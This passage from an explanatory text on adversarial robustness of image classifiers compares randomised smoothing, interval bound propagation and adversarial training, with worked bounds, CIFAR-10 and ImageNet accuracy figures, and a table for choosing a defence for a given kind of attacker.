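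Smoothing uses randomness, as did several of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but its bound holds even if the attacker knows σ, computes perfect gradients and averages over any number of noise draws. Random resizing, by contrast, seemed robust because attacks had not averaged over its random choices. RobustBench warns in its documentation that randomised defences often only hamper gradient-based attacks, but it exempts those with proofs. Smoothing's guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a defender who skips the noise to save time loses the guarantee.

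### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation suits ℓ∞ budgets. It is the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges described earlier for a small MNIST network. If the inputs to a layer have centres c and half-widths r, the outputs of a layer with weights W and offsets b have

centre = W·c + b, half-width = |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. The centre is 0.8 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The prediction is certain if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

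These limits can be much too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Ordinary networks therefore rarely pass, so the defender has to train the network on the worst scores within the intervals. This keeps the intervals narrow but also limits what the network can learn.

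Mistakes in software can also undermine a proof. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Certified and empirical accuracy compared

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking includes a small network from 2020 that is certified against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Later certified networks have done somewhat better.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Proven |
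|---|---|---|---|
| Certified five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

The adversarially trained network labels more images correctly under attack than the certified network does without one. A better attack could still lower its 73.71% accuracy under attack, but not the certified network's guaranteed 32.24%, provided the proof and the program are correct. Researchers have attacked adversarially trained networks for years, so a drop of about 40 points, which would close the gap, seems very unlikely.

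Certification reduces accuracy less for small ℓ2 perturbations. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. Diffusion purification also denoises images with a diffusion model before classifying them, but it has no proof of robustness.

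An ℓ2 certificate covers very little of an ℓ∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 requires Φ⁻¹(p_A) to be about 7, which no realistic number of samples can establish. Raising σ to 1 lowers the required p_A to 96%, but noise that strong hides most of the picture.

The defences also differ in how much computation they require at run time. An adversarially trained network needs one pass per image, and computing interval bounds adds roughly two more. A smoothing certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies of an image needs 100,000 passes, although a prediction without a certificate needs far fewer.

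### Choosing a defence for a given attacker

It helps to ask first how often attacks will happen. Suppose that every mistake costs the same and that an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training then reduces the total number of mistakes if the share of attacked images exceeds

loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + robust accuracy)

The threshold is 1.1 / (1.1 + 73.7), or about 1.5%, for the leading CIFAR-10 network and 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, for the average ImageNet model in Bunzel's study. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the ImageNet threshold falls to about 0.2%.

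A certificate is most useful when the system can refuse to answer, because it can then act on certified predictions and send the rest to a person. If an attacker has changed an image by less than the certified radius, the classifier must give the original the same prediction, since the original lies within that radius of the image received. A certified prediction may still be wrong, but an attacker who stayed within the radius did not cause the mistake.

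| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Attacks are rare and do little harm | Ordinary training |
| The attacker makes small changes under one known norm | Adversarial training at that norm and budget |
| The attacker can choose among several norms | Training on all of them, judged by the worst case for each image |
| The attacker can rotate images or add stickers | Training and testing on those changes specifically |
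| A mistake is very costly, and small ℓ2 changes are the threat | Randomised smoothing, if there is time for many passes |
| A mistake is very costly, and ℓ∞ changes are the threat | Interval bounds, if low clean accuracy is acceptable or a person can handle refusals |
| The attacker can submit any image at all | None of these alone; limit what the classifier can decide without a person |
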